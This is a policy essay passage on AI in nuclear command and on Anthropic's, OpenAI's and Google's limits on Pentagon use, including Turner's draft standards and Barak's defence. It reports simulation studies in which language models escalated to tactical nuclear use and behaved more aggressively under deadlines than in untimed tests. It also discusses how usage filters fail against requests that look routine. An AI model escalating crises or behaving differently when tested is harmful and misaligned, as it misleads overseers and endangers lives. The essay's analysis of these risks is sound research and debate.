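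Some senators tried to strengthen this in 2026. A bill summarised in March in the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) would prohibit using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a categorical ban into its draft of the annual defence bill, covering any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Arms Control Today reports that the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which would have covered the planning layer. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

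France and Britain use a wider formula, promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used nearly the same words. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning, analysis and advice, but the formula only requires people to be involved in these tasks and does not exclude AI from them.

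The UN General Assembly went further on December 1, 2025, with *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also known as resolution 80/23. Member states demanded that people keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons until those weapons are eliminated. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Even this was not a broad ban, since the Assembly accepted that some of these systems would contain AI.

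The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of these have nuclear weapons, and two of the six, France and Britain, voted against a text that quoted their own formula. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that no nuclear weapons state voted in favour. China, which had made the 2024 statement with Biden, abstained.

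These votes show that states willing to make a promise about the launch decision will resist a UN demand that covers the whole command system. They don't mean that the opponents want machines to launch missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the Trump administration's general hostility to international rules on AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding.

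Researchers have mostly backed a version close to the narrow ban. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition asking governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. One limit its organisers suggested to negotiators was a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions, to AI systems.

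On December 4, 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### False alarms and shared mistakes

Early-warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. In 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. In 1980, a faulty chip caused more false warnings of incoming missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he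 thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

False alarms are dangerous because real attacks are rare. If software checks for an attack every hour and wrongly reports one in 1 of every 100,000 checks, it will raise a false alarm about once every 11 years. If a real attack comes on average once in 1,000 years, about 99 percent of the alarms will be false.

The United States therefore looks for confirmation from both satellites and radars, which should fail for different reasons. If each has the error rate above and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in the same hour only about once in a million years, so an alarm from both would almost certainly be real.

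Now suppose the same AI model interprets the satellite and radar data. If just 1% of its mistakes about the satellite data come with the same mistake about the radar data, a double false alarm will happen about once every 1,100 years. That is nearly as often as a real attack in this example, so an alarm from both sensors would be only slightly more likely to be real than false. Engineers call such shared mistakes correlated errors, and an army could introduce them without changing its sensors.

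A president would also have little time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. Detecting the launch, analyzing it and calling the president take up part of that time. In the 2025 resolution, the General Assembly expressed concern that AI could leave even less time to decide and that its hallucinations, or invented outputs, could mislead decision-makers. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI could amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information.

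Officers may also defer to a machine that is usually right. Petrov distrusted his system partly because it was new and he knew it had flaws. An officer whose software had performed perfectly for ten years would find it harder to overrule.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with language models offer some evidence about the decision layer. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

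On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional force to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident in the game made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent wasn't told that it was an accident.

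At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a lasting concession, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-threats more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it had a deadline.

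This tendency seems general rather than specific to Payne's game, although its strength varies. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five earlier models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five models escalated, but nuclear attacks were rare. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with more than a hundred national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts made broadly similar choices but differed significantly on particular actions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to proliferation and arms control.

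These games don't measure how likely a real command system is to start a war. Payne's models played heads of state, and no government has announced plans to put a language model in that role. The models had no advisers or allies, and nobody would die if they chose badly. There were only 21 games, and no human players faced the same scenarios for comparison. The companies have since released newer models, which might behave differently.

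The results are more relevant to AI used for advice. If a staff officer asked one of these models for options in a crisis, it might leave out concessions or treat a limited nuclear strike as an ordinary next step. GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines is especially concerning because someone who tested it without time pressure would have thought it much safer than it was.

### The case for AI in early warning

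The same false alarms can also be used to argue for AI. A model trained on decades of sensor data might have recognised the 1983 alarm as sunlight on clouds, and software that checked the apparent attack in 1979 against radar could have dismissed it within seconds. Agahi thinks AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. Even a critic like the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026).

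US Strategic Command, which operates American nuclear forces, favours using AI in the earlier layers. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making by informing leaders faster and more efficiently, but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". His position combines the narrow ban with active support for AI in warning, analysis and planning.

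Fausto fears that AI will shorten decision time, while supporters of AI expect it to give leaders more time. If software cuts the analysis of a warning from five minutes to one, the president could have four extra minutes to think, call the other side or wait for a second radar. But commanders could also use those four minutes to launch sooner, or to justify keeping missiles ready to fire before enemy warheads land. The effect depends on the procedures for using the time saved, which a researcher improving the software doesn't control.

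### Testing a warning system

A researcher who accepts only the narrow ban can test an AI warning system, because that ban doesn't cover warning. A researcher who wants a broad ban shouldn't help install such a system, but she might still test one already in service, because refusing would leave it in place with its faults undiscovered.

A researcher could measure false alarms quite well. Satellites record ordinary days, forest fires and test launches, so she would have years of data without an attack. She could also feed false warnings to officers in exercises and count how often the officers overrule them.

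She could not measure how the system performs in a nuclear war, because nobody has recordings of one. A model could make errors even in a crisis that ends peacefully, since both sides might move submarines, disperse bombers and jam each other's radars in ways that were absent from its training data. David Parnas's reason for leaving the missile-shield panel applies here. She could certify that the system rarely raises false alarms in peacetime, but should decline to certify that leaders can rely on it in a crisis.

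Her decision should also depend on what the military will do with a good result. An AI tool that gives analysts an extra reason to doubt an alarm probably makes an accidental war less likely. But if commanders plan to use the same tool to replace the analysts, or independent software on one of the two sensors, her certificate could make such a war more likely.

A fail-safe review would suit a researcher who wants no AI in nuclear command, because they could recommend taking some out. Reviewers look for ways an accident, a hacker or a mistaken order could lead to a launch, and they propose safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that take account of AI.

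### Working with nuclear agencies

Some work with nuclear agencies does not involve command. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's warheads, to find out whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic can't judge this alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. In 2025 the two organisations announced a classifier, a program to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones about subjects such as power stations or medicine. In early tests on artificial conversations, it caught about 95 percent of the dangerous questions and flagged none of the harmless ones.

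Even a broad ban would permit this work, since a filter on a public chatbot is not part of any of the six layers. The main objection would come from people who refuse all cooperation with a weapons agency, but most of the people who know which details are dangerous work for such agencies.

OpenAI's work with the American nuclear laboratories is harder to classify. In January 2025 it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists there and at Livermore and Sandia to use. OpenAI said the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. The laboratories also design and maintain warheads. A model that helped them predict how a warhead's parts age would be outside nuclear command but would still help keep the weapon usable.

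U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117* has since made more cooperation possible by letting the NNSA support national security AI research outside its own department, if the other party pays the full cost and the work doesn't interfere with the NNSA's nuclear mission. A researcher who wants nothing to do with nuclear weapons therefore needs a wider rule than "no AI in nuclear command".

### Why this line is so popular

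The narrow ban has unusually wide support. Biden and Xi agreed on it, a US Strategic Command chief endorsed it, and Republicans on the Senate committee accepted a version that Democrats had drafted. A mistaken launch could kill millions and could not be reversed, so even people enthusiastic about military AI see little reason to take the risk. Each nuclear power also benefits if its rivals keep people in charge.

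The ban also requires little sacrifice from leaders. They rarely want to give up their own authority, so a president who promises to make the decision personally is usually promising what he already intended to do. A ban on AI in warning or planning would require a much larger sacrifice, which may be why no nuclear-armed state has offered one.

States still have some incentive to break even the narrow ban. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader can make the threat more believable by handing the launch to a machine and giving up the chance to back down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective for this reason. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, so it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, although the system reportedly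 still involved people. In 2019 two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an automated system because warning times were shrinking.

### Chatbots and the people who brief commanders

General-purpose models could influence nuclear decisions without being part of any nuclear system. Suppose a major at Strategic Command has 40 intelligence reports to read before a morning briefing, and she asks a chatbot to summarize them. Five Russian submarines have left port when two or three would be normal, and the chatbot labels this "unprecedented". It omits a report that the Russian navy had scheduled an exercise. Her general raises the alert level, and Russian officers notice.

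Nobody in this example has put AI into a sensor, a communications network or a launch system. The general made the decision, so the example is consistent with the Biden–Xi statement and probably with the Senate committee's ban. The French and British formula might cover the summary if it was "critical to informing" a nuclear decision, but the major could not have known that when she asked for it.

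This kind of use is likely to spread as the Pentagon gives its staff leading models. OpenAI's engineers may also work at combatant commands, including Strategic Command. A researcher who improves how a chatbot summarises documents may never learn that officers have used it for a nuclear briefing, particularly if it runs on an air-gapped network.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. For briefings, a commander could require staff to label any text a model has written, read the original reports behind every claim about nuclear forces, and have a second officer prepare an assessment without AI. A safety researcher could help design and test these rules, but only the command could enforce them.

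## No autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance

The companies that supply chatbots to the Pentagon accept most military work but rule out a few uses. Anthropic has two such limits, OpenAI has three, and Google has a weaker version of Anthropic's two. Among safety researchers, Boaz Barak defended OpenAI's terms in March 2026, and Alex Turner drafted much stricter ones for Google before he resigned.

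People who propose this boundary generally want armed forces to have good AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a February 2026 company statement that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies. The Pentagon was already using the company's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and he wanted this to continue. People with this view need a specific reason for each use they forbid.

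### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed the dispute. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

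Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons could not match the judgment of trained troops without proper oversight, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist yet. But he also thought these weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Although Anthropic refused to supply its models for use in them, it had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The Pentagon had not accepted.

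Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance because it was "incompatible with democratic values". The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine records that may each reveal little into a picture of someone's whole life, and do this for millions of people. Amodei thought that if such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up. A better model would make this problem worse, though it would weaken his objection to autonomous weapons.

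The two reasons overlap a little. Amodei also told the Pentagon in an email that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a complaint about reliability. But his objection about democratic values would still apply to a model that collected exactly what its user wanted.

Neither of Anthropic's exceptions rules out help with targeting. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. Biddle cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" while bombing Iran. If an officer approved each attack, this use fell under neither exception. On the first day of that war, an American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren. Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Claude in that strike. Even if it had, that use might have fallen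 under neither exception.

Anthropic can reply that a person who approves an attack can also stop it and answer for it afterwards. That is a good reason to draw a line at full autonomy, provided the person does some real checking before approving. Anthropic's two exceptions don't define how much checking is required.

### When the reliability objection expires

A commenter on an online forum noticed that Amodei's statement gave a moral reason for the limit on mass surveillance but treated autonomous weapons as "not wrong but early". The commenter concluded that Anthropic would happily power weapons with no human in the loop once its models were good enough, and worried that some employees who supported the company had missed this.

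In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*, law professor Dorf (2026) asked whether using autonomous weapons might be a moral obligation if they became less likely than soldiers to attack civilians. He compared this to the question of replacing human drivers with self-driving cars. He had no strong view about such future weapons, but he thought the failures of present models should be taken into account now.

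A supplier that plans to lift its ban one day should also decide whether "reliable" means a low error rate or a low total number of errors. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks a week and hit the wrong people in one of them. An autonomous system that errs in 1 of 200 attacks has half that error rate. But if it is so cheap and quick that commanders order 500 attacks a week, it will hit the wrong people two or three times a week. Amodei's statement did not set a standard for either measure.

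Another reader gave a reason to oppose autonomous weapons that would hold however reliable they became. Soldiers are ordinary people who can refuse to shoot their neighbours, and rulers have had to take this into account. Weapons that need almost no staff would remove that restraint, most completely if they were perfectly reliable. Amodei came close to this argument in a January essay that, according to the court, called for "bright red lines" on both surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If he had also relied on it in February, both of Anthropic's limits would have rested on the same principle, and progress in AI would not have threatened either.

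### OpenAI's three limits

On February 28, OpenAI published extracts from its new agreement with the Pentagon and listed three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

The contract lets the military use the model for "all lawful purposes", with restrictions. The model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those for which the same rules already require a person's approval.

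A flat ban would prohibit the army from using the model to choose which trucks in a convoy a group of drones will attack, with nobody approving the choice. OpenAI's clause forbids this only if a rule requires human control here. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every attack, so officials could argue that the clause doesn't apply. The clause would let OpenAI treat some violations of existing rules as breaches of contract, but it doesn't forbid anything that those rules allow.

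OpenAI said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the government could not weaken the limits by changing those laws and policies. The published text gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, beside a requirement to test autonomous systems, but not beside the phrase about human control. The two sides could therefore disagree about which version applies once the Pentagon finishes rewriting the directive.

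The company also relied on its cloud-only rule, because it said a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This argument is good for a drone that has to keep working when its radio is jammed, but weaker for a missile that flies to fixed coordinates, because a model in a distant data centre could choose those coordinates.

The surveillance clause attracted the most criticism. At first it barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof.

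On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language that bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

The amendment dealt with the purchased records that worried Amodei. But because it covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, it may not protect Americans whose messages the military picks up while spying on foreigners. It also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that the law applies too, or a government lawyer could argue that it permits any legal surveillance.

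OpenAI's spokesperson restated the three limits to Biddle in September without the qualifications. The contract records that Biddle obtained include a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it, so outsiders can't tell whether it strengthens the limits.

### Barak's defence

In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak wrote that he would rather his company did no work on weapons or spying. In defending the agreement, he first argues that AI could help a government destroy democracy. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large, obedient bureaucracies. In East Germany, 1 percent of the population served as informants, in addition to the secret police's full-time staff. AI agents could do the work of these bureaucracies and informants without leaking documents or disobeying illegal orders.

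Barak imagined an American tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent might be well aligned and still have no information about why it was given a particular name. A human auditor might work out the reason from reading the news after work. If Barak is right, making each agent behave well would not be enough, and someone would also have to monitor how the agency used all of them together.

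Barak thought critics focused too much on the wording of the contract. He valued it as a shared understanding of what the military would do, and said the real test would be OpenAI's safeguards. He argued that these did not have to be perfect, because mass surveillance is by definition large in scale. If a filter has an independent 1 percent chance of catching each improper request, someone who sends 1,000 of them has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting them all through.

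The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the filter has an independent chance of catching each request. A reader replying to *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* pointed out that each request might look like ordinary data analysis. A filter that can't detect the first request probably won't detect the other 999 either. The reader doubted that OpenAI had even a 50 percent chance of stopping a Pentagon acting in bad faith. Barak accepted that surveillance would need different safeguards from those against biological weapons or hacking, but thought researchers could develop them in the same general way, by measuring the risk and testing ways to reduce it.

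He was less worried about autonomous weapons, which he called "ultimately a question of capabilities". Governments have no built-in reason to use a weapon that doesn't work, he argued, but they always have a reason to spy on people who might remove them from power. Anthropic draws a similar distinction between its two limits. His argument may be too optimistic about weapons, since an army that is losing a war might accept one that often attacks the wrong people. The Pentagon's January strategy also favors speed.

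Barak called helping people select targets "a very heavy burden" and said OpenAI should not expand into it without very extensive testing of safety and reliability, but he didn't propose a ban. This position is close to that of researchers who are willing to test targeting systems. Another reader objected that an alignment researcher was defending a company that was helping to wage an aggressive war, and asked what alignment could mean if it only made AI obey powerful owners. Neither Barak's tests nor OpenAI's three limits concern whether a war is just.

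### Google's "should not"

In an April 2026 agreement, Google opened its models to "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks, The Next Web reported. The contract states that Google's AI isn't meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, which it takes to include choosing targets, and that it "should not be used for" them. The clause ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".

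Contracts normally use "shall not" or "will not" to create a duty, and "should not" sounds more like advice. The final phrase is also a problem because it might apply to both uses, in which case the contract would allow mass surveillance of Americans with proper supervision. A Google spokesperson repeated the same construction in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

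Google's terms improve on the other companies', at least on paper, because they mention target selection and so call for human oversight even when a model only chooses targets and something else attacks them. But Google has no veto over lawful operations, and legal experts told reporters that the safety clauses could not be enforced, according to The Decoder. Google also did not keep full discretion over its safety stack, as OpenAI says it did.

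A company can also keep to a limit by declining a project. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. The withdrawal set a clearer limit than anything in the contract Google signed two months later.

The table compares the three companies' terms with Turner's draft.

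| Terms | What they forbid | Whom the surveillance limit protects | Whether they bind the military | Effect of "where law or policy requires" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare | Americans | Yes, by contract | None: the limits cover lawful uses too |
| OpenAI | Intentional domestic surveillance, independently directing autonomous weapons, some high-stakes decisions | US persons and nationals | Yes, by contract | The limits on weapons and decisions apply only where another rule already requires a person |
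| Google | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight | People covered by "domestic", which may mean anyone in the United States | Doubtful, because of "should not" and the lack of a veto | The phrase is absent, but Google cannot veto lawful uses |
| Turner's draft | Attacks without a person's judgment on each one, and profiling from bulk data | Everyone, with extra protection for Americans and anyone in the United States | No, because Google signed other terms | None: the company would refuse lawful uses that failed its standards |

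### Turner's first standard

Turner's framework is the most detailed boundary of this kind that a safety researcher has drafted. He backed its two standards with an internal review body and rules on where models may run. The first standard requires "appropriate human control" over each decision to attack.

An identifiable, legally accountable person must form an independent judgment about each attack. That person has to consider what the target is, how many civilians the attack might harm, and what the law of armed conflict requires. Two of its main rules are distinction, which means telling fighters from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. A commander must also take responsibility for the system's overall pattern of use, including cases where every reviewer makes a defensible decision but the system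 keeps sending them weak evidence.

The standard covers a model even if it is only one part of a targeting system. If Google's model ranked the targets and another company's software guided the missiles, Google would still have to ask how people decided to attack. The standard also covers force meant to injure or incapacitate, and it applies to police and immigration agencies as well as armies. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon does not cover domestic agencies such as the FBI.

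A system fails the standard if its speed, volume or complexity prevents people from really evaluating each attack, even if a person formally approves every one. This is the main difference from the companies' terms. A person who presses "approve" every five seconds arguably keeps a weapon from being fully autonomous under Anthropic's limit, but would not satisfy Turner's standard.

Turner allows two exceptions that leave room for disagreement: weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and drones, and research on autonomous systems as long as nobody uses them against real targets. That limit would not stop a researcher from building a fully autonomous weapon for later use and testing it on a range. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, made a related criticism of the AI companies. She told Biddle that they had maintained their "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons long after signing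 contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. "Autonomous systems" might mean self-driving lorries, so the contracts don't prove a contradiction.

Turner's standard would also make a military less effective. Suppose jamming cuts a drone off from its operator. The standard would let the drone finish attacking a tank the operator had already chosen, but not find and attack a second one. Ukrainian soldiers might reasonably think this rule favours an enemy who doesn't follow it.

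### 4.8 minutes for each target

If a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 10 people divide them equally, each person reviews 100 in an eight-hour shift. That leaves an average of 4.8 minutes for each recommendation.

That might be enough time to check that a known radar is still standing in an empty field, but probably not to decide whether a man is a fighter based on whom he calls, or to find out who else lives in his building. Turner's framework therefore assesses the time for each decision relative to its difficulty and sets no minimum number of minutes.

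If breaks and other work take a quarter of each shift, the average falls to 3.6 minutes per recommendation, and reviewers will have even less time when many recommendations arrive at once. If the army spreads 10 reviewers across the whole day, only three or four will be on duty at any time. When a battle begins and 300 recommendations arrive in an hour, three reviewers will have 36 seconds for each.

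Reviewers need adequate information as much as they need time. Someone who sees only a map marker and "94 percent confidence" can't form an independent judgment, however long they have. They would need to see the original images or messages and know roughly how often the system is wrong about that kind of target. They would also need to be free to reject targets. If silence counts as approval, or if a commander questions someone for rejecting several targets, reviewers will probably approve more.

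An auditor could test the reviewers directly. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the reviewers catch 40, the army will make 10 mistaken attacks that day, and if they catch 10, it will make 40. The average review time is 4.8 minutes in both cases. The auditor could estimate which case is closer to the truth by secretly adding recommendations she knows are wrong and making sure nobody can act on them. This would be a good job for a safety researcher who does not want to build the targeting system.

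Turner wanted the company's reviewers to consider several factors together, including the number of recommendations per reviewer, the quality of the information, the interface design and the pace of operations. A fixed minimum time would be easy to evade, because a reviewer could leave each case open for five minutes without reading it. But without a minimum, a company that wants the contract can more easily persuade itself that 36 seconds is appropriate.

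### Turner's second standard

The second standard bars the government from using the company's AI to profile people from bulk data unless the government already has particular facts about them. A profile here includes a threat assessment, a risk score or a prediction about an individual. Bulk data is any dataset about a substantial number of people, including one the government bought or copied from public websites.

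Suppose a military base buys the phone locations of two million people in a nearby city. Officers want a model to list everyone who has passed the base more than five times in a month and rate how suspicious each person is. The standard forbids this because nobody on the list has done anything in particular to attract attention. Officers could still use the data to count the phones that pass the gate each hour, since the count identifies nobody.

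Suppose a guard sees a man photograph the fence on three nights and learns his name. These facts are about him in particular, so in a foreign country the officers could ask the model to analyse his records, if the analysis was lawful and proportionate to the threat. In the United States, they would first need a judge's approval for that specific man.

The framework also bars officers from investigating a man further just because the model flagged him. A person must find a reason in evidence that didn't come from the model. Officers also can't get around the standard with a general order to investigate everyone of a certain nationality.

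OpenAI's amended clause forbids "intentional" surveillance, while Turner's standard depends on what happens to the data. If the military accidentally collects an American's messages while spying on someone abroad, Turner's strict rules for Americans still apply. He also anticipated the argument that an agency hasn't "collected" data until an analyst looks at it, so his standard applies once the data enters a system where the company's AI processes it.

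### Protection that depends on nationality

Anthropic's surveillance limit protects Americans, and the company says it supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. One reader of Amodei's statement asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of everybody else was fine. The same question applies to OpenAI's clause about "U.S. persons and nationals" and Google's about "domestic" surveillance.

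Barak answered that governments have unique power over their own citizens. An American president who reads foreigners' messages may wrong them, but he can't use the messages to prosecute an opponent in a French election, as he could with a rival at home. Barak thought spying on foreigners mattered too, and was somewhat reassured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies were not yet using OpenAI's service.

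This is a good reason for anyone trying to protect American democracy to focus on domestic surveillance. But it doesn't fit Anthropic's later statement that mass surveillance of Americans violates "fundamental rights", because foreigners presumably have fundamental rights too. It is also weak in wartime, because the US military has far more power over a man in a city it is bombing than over a man in Ohio, and a mistaken profile could get the first man killed. And if AI companies in every country protected only their fellow citizens, everyone would still be exposed to surveillance by foreign armies.

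Turner's basic ban on profiling covers foreigners as well as Americans, and it prohibits analysis based only on someone's religion, ethnicity, national origin or political expression. He acknowledged that the moral case doesn't depend on nationality, and gave "political and legal realities" as the reason for Americans' extra protection.

His rules are loosest in war zones, where the military may use AI to identify previously unknown people as long as a person makes an independent judgment before any attack. Officers would need facts from a separate source to continue analysing anyone identified this way. Read literally, the framework doesn't require a separate source before an attack on that person, although anyone applying the law of armed conflict carefully ought to want one.

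### Influence operations

None of these limits mentions propaganda. In *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation?*, a European forum user complained that Anthropic would fight the Pentagon over surveillance of Americans but not over disinformation aimed at foreigners. The user noted that the US military had spread false information about vaccines in the Philippines, and suggested it might next try to change European opinion about Greenland.

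Others replied that Anthropic's general usage policy forbids disinformation, and that naming two red lines does not mean approving everything else. They also cited its policy on exceptions for governments, which gives disinformation campaigns as an example of what remains forbidden. The post's author answered that an example from one agreement doesn't show what is in the others.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed in its talks with the Pentagon to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two. This gives the critic some support, because a ban on disinformation could have been among the restrictions Anthropic agreed to drop. But it doesn't show that the military used Claude for propaganda, or that Anthropic would have helped it do so.

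Turner's standards wouldn't rule out election disinformation either. Someone could use a model to write 10,000 fake posts to influence a foreign election without attacking anyone or profiling individual voters. A researcher who opposes mass surveillance because it damages democracy has much the same reason to oppose such posts, but would need a separate rule against deceiving the public, at home or abroad.

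## The law as the only limit

Anthropic's two limits and Alex Turner's draft standards both forbid things the law allows. Pentagon officials object to any limit of this kind because they think only elected governments should decide what armed forces may do. On this view, safety researchers who help a military, and their employers, should set no limits beyond the law on how it uses their work.

### The Pentagon's case

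An elected government answers to voters for the force it uses. Congress can refuse funding, question officials and change the law, and courts-martial can try soldiers who break the law of war. Voters didn't elect Anthropic's chief executive and can't remove him if they think his rules endanger troops. Other companies may also set worse limits than Anthropic's. One might refuse to let its model help defend an ally because it hopes to sell products to the attacker.

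Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued on democratic grounds in February 2026 that no company should add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He told reporters that Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations and the military complies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* reports that he still wanted guardrails, but lawful ones "tuned for military applications".

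Michael also feared that a supplier could fail troops in the middle of a fight. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he recalled imagining the software going down, or being stopped by a guardrail or refusal, and putting "our people at risk". Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work until shortly before then, so the military had no ready substitute.

Michael's favourite example was a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to react. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that he put a similar case to Dario Amodei in December 2025 and was outraged by the answer. But by Michael's own account in The Republic, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and then for a drone swarm. He rejected case-by-case exceptions because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over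 the next 20 years.

That argument is better than the one about the missile. Companies can amend a contract quickly, as OpenAI did within days of announcing its own, but a commander under attack may not have days. A contract could let the commander act first and report afterwards. This would deal with most emergencies, but it wouldn't help if developers had trained the model to refuse.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already turned the argument into purchasing policy. The Department of War said in the January 9 strategy memo that it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The 180-day deadline for adding "any lawful use" to contracts was July 8.

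Another order in the same memo weakens Michael's case. It required him to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". Michael had cited the Pentagon's regulations on autonomy as a reason company limits were unnecessary. The main regulation, Directive 3000.09, is not a statute, so the board could apparently waive parts of it, though the memo doesn't mention the directive. Someone asked to rely on the law should know which rules officials can set aside by themselves.

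### Controlling operations and declining to sell

Officials often merge two claims: that suppliers may not control military operations, and that they may not decline to sell for certain uses.

A company interferes in a military operation if it sees officers using its model to plan a raid and switches the model off because it disapproves of the target. Telling the army before the sale that nobody may connect the model to a fully autonomous weapon is different. The army can buy from someone else, and if it accepts the terms, the company takes no part in deciding whom to attack. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them although the US military could lawfully use them, and this gave the company no control over air force operations.

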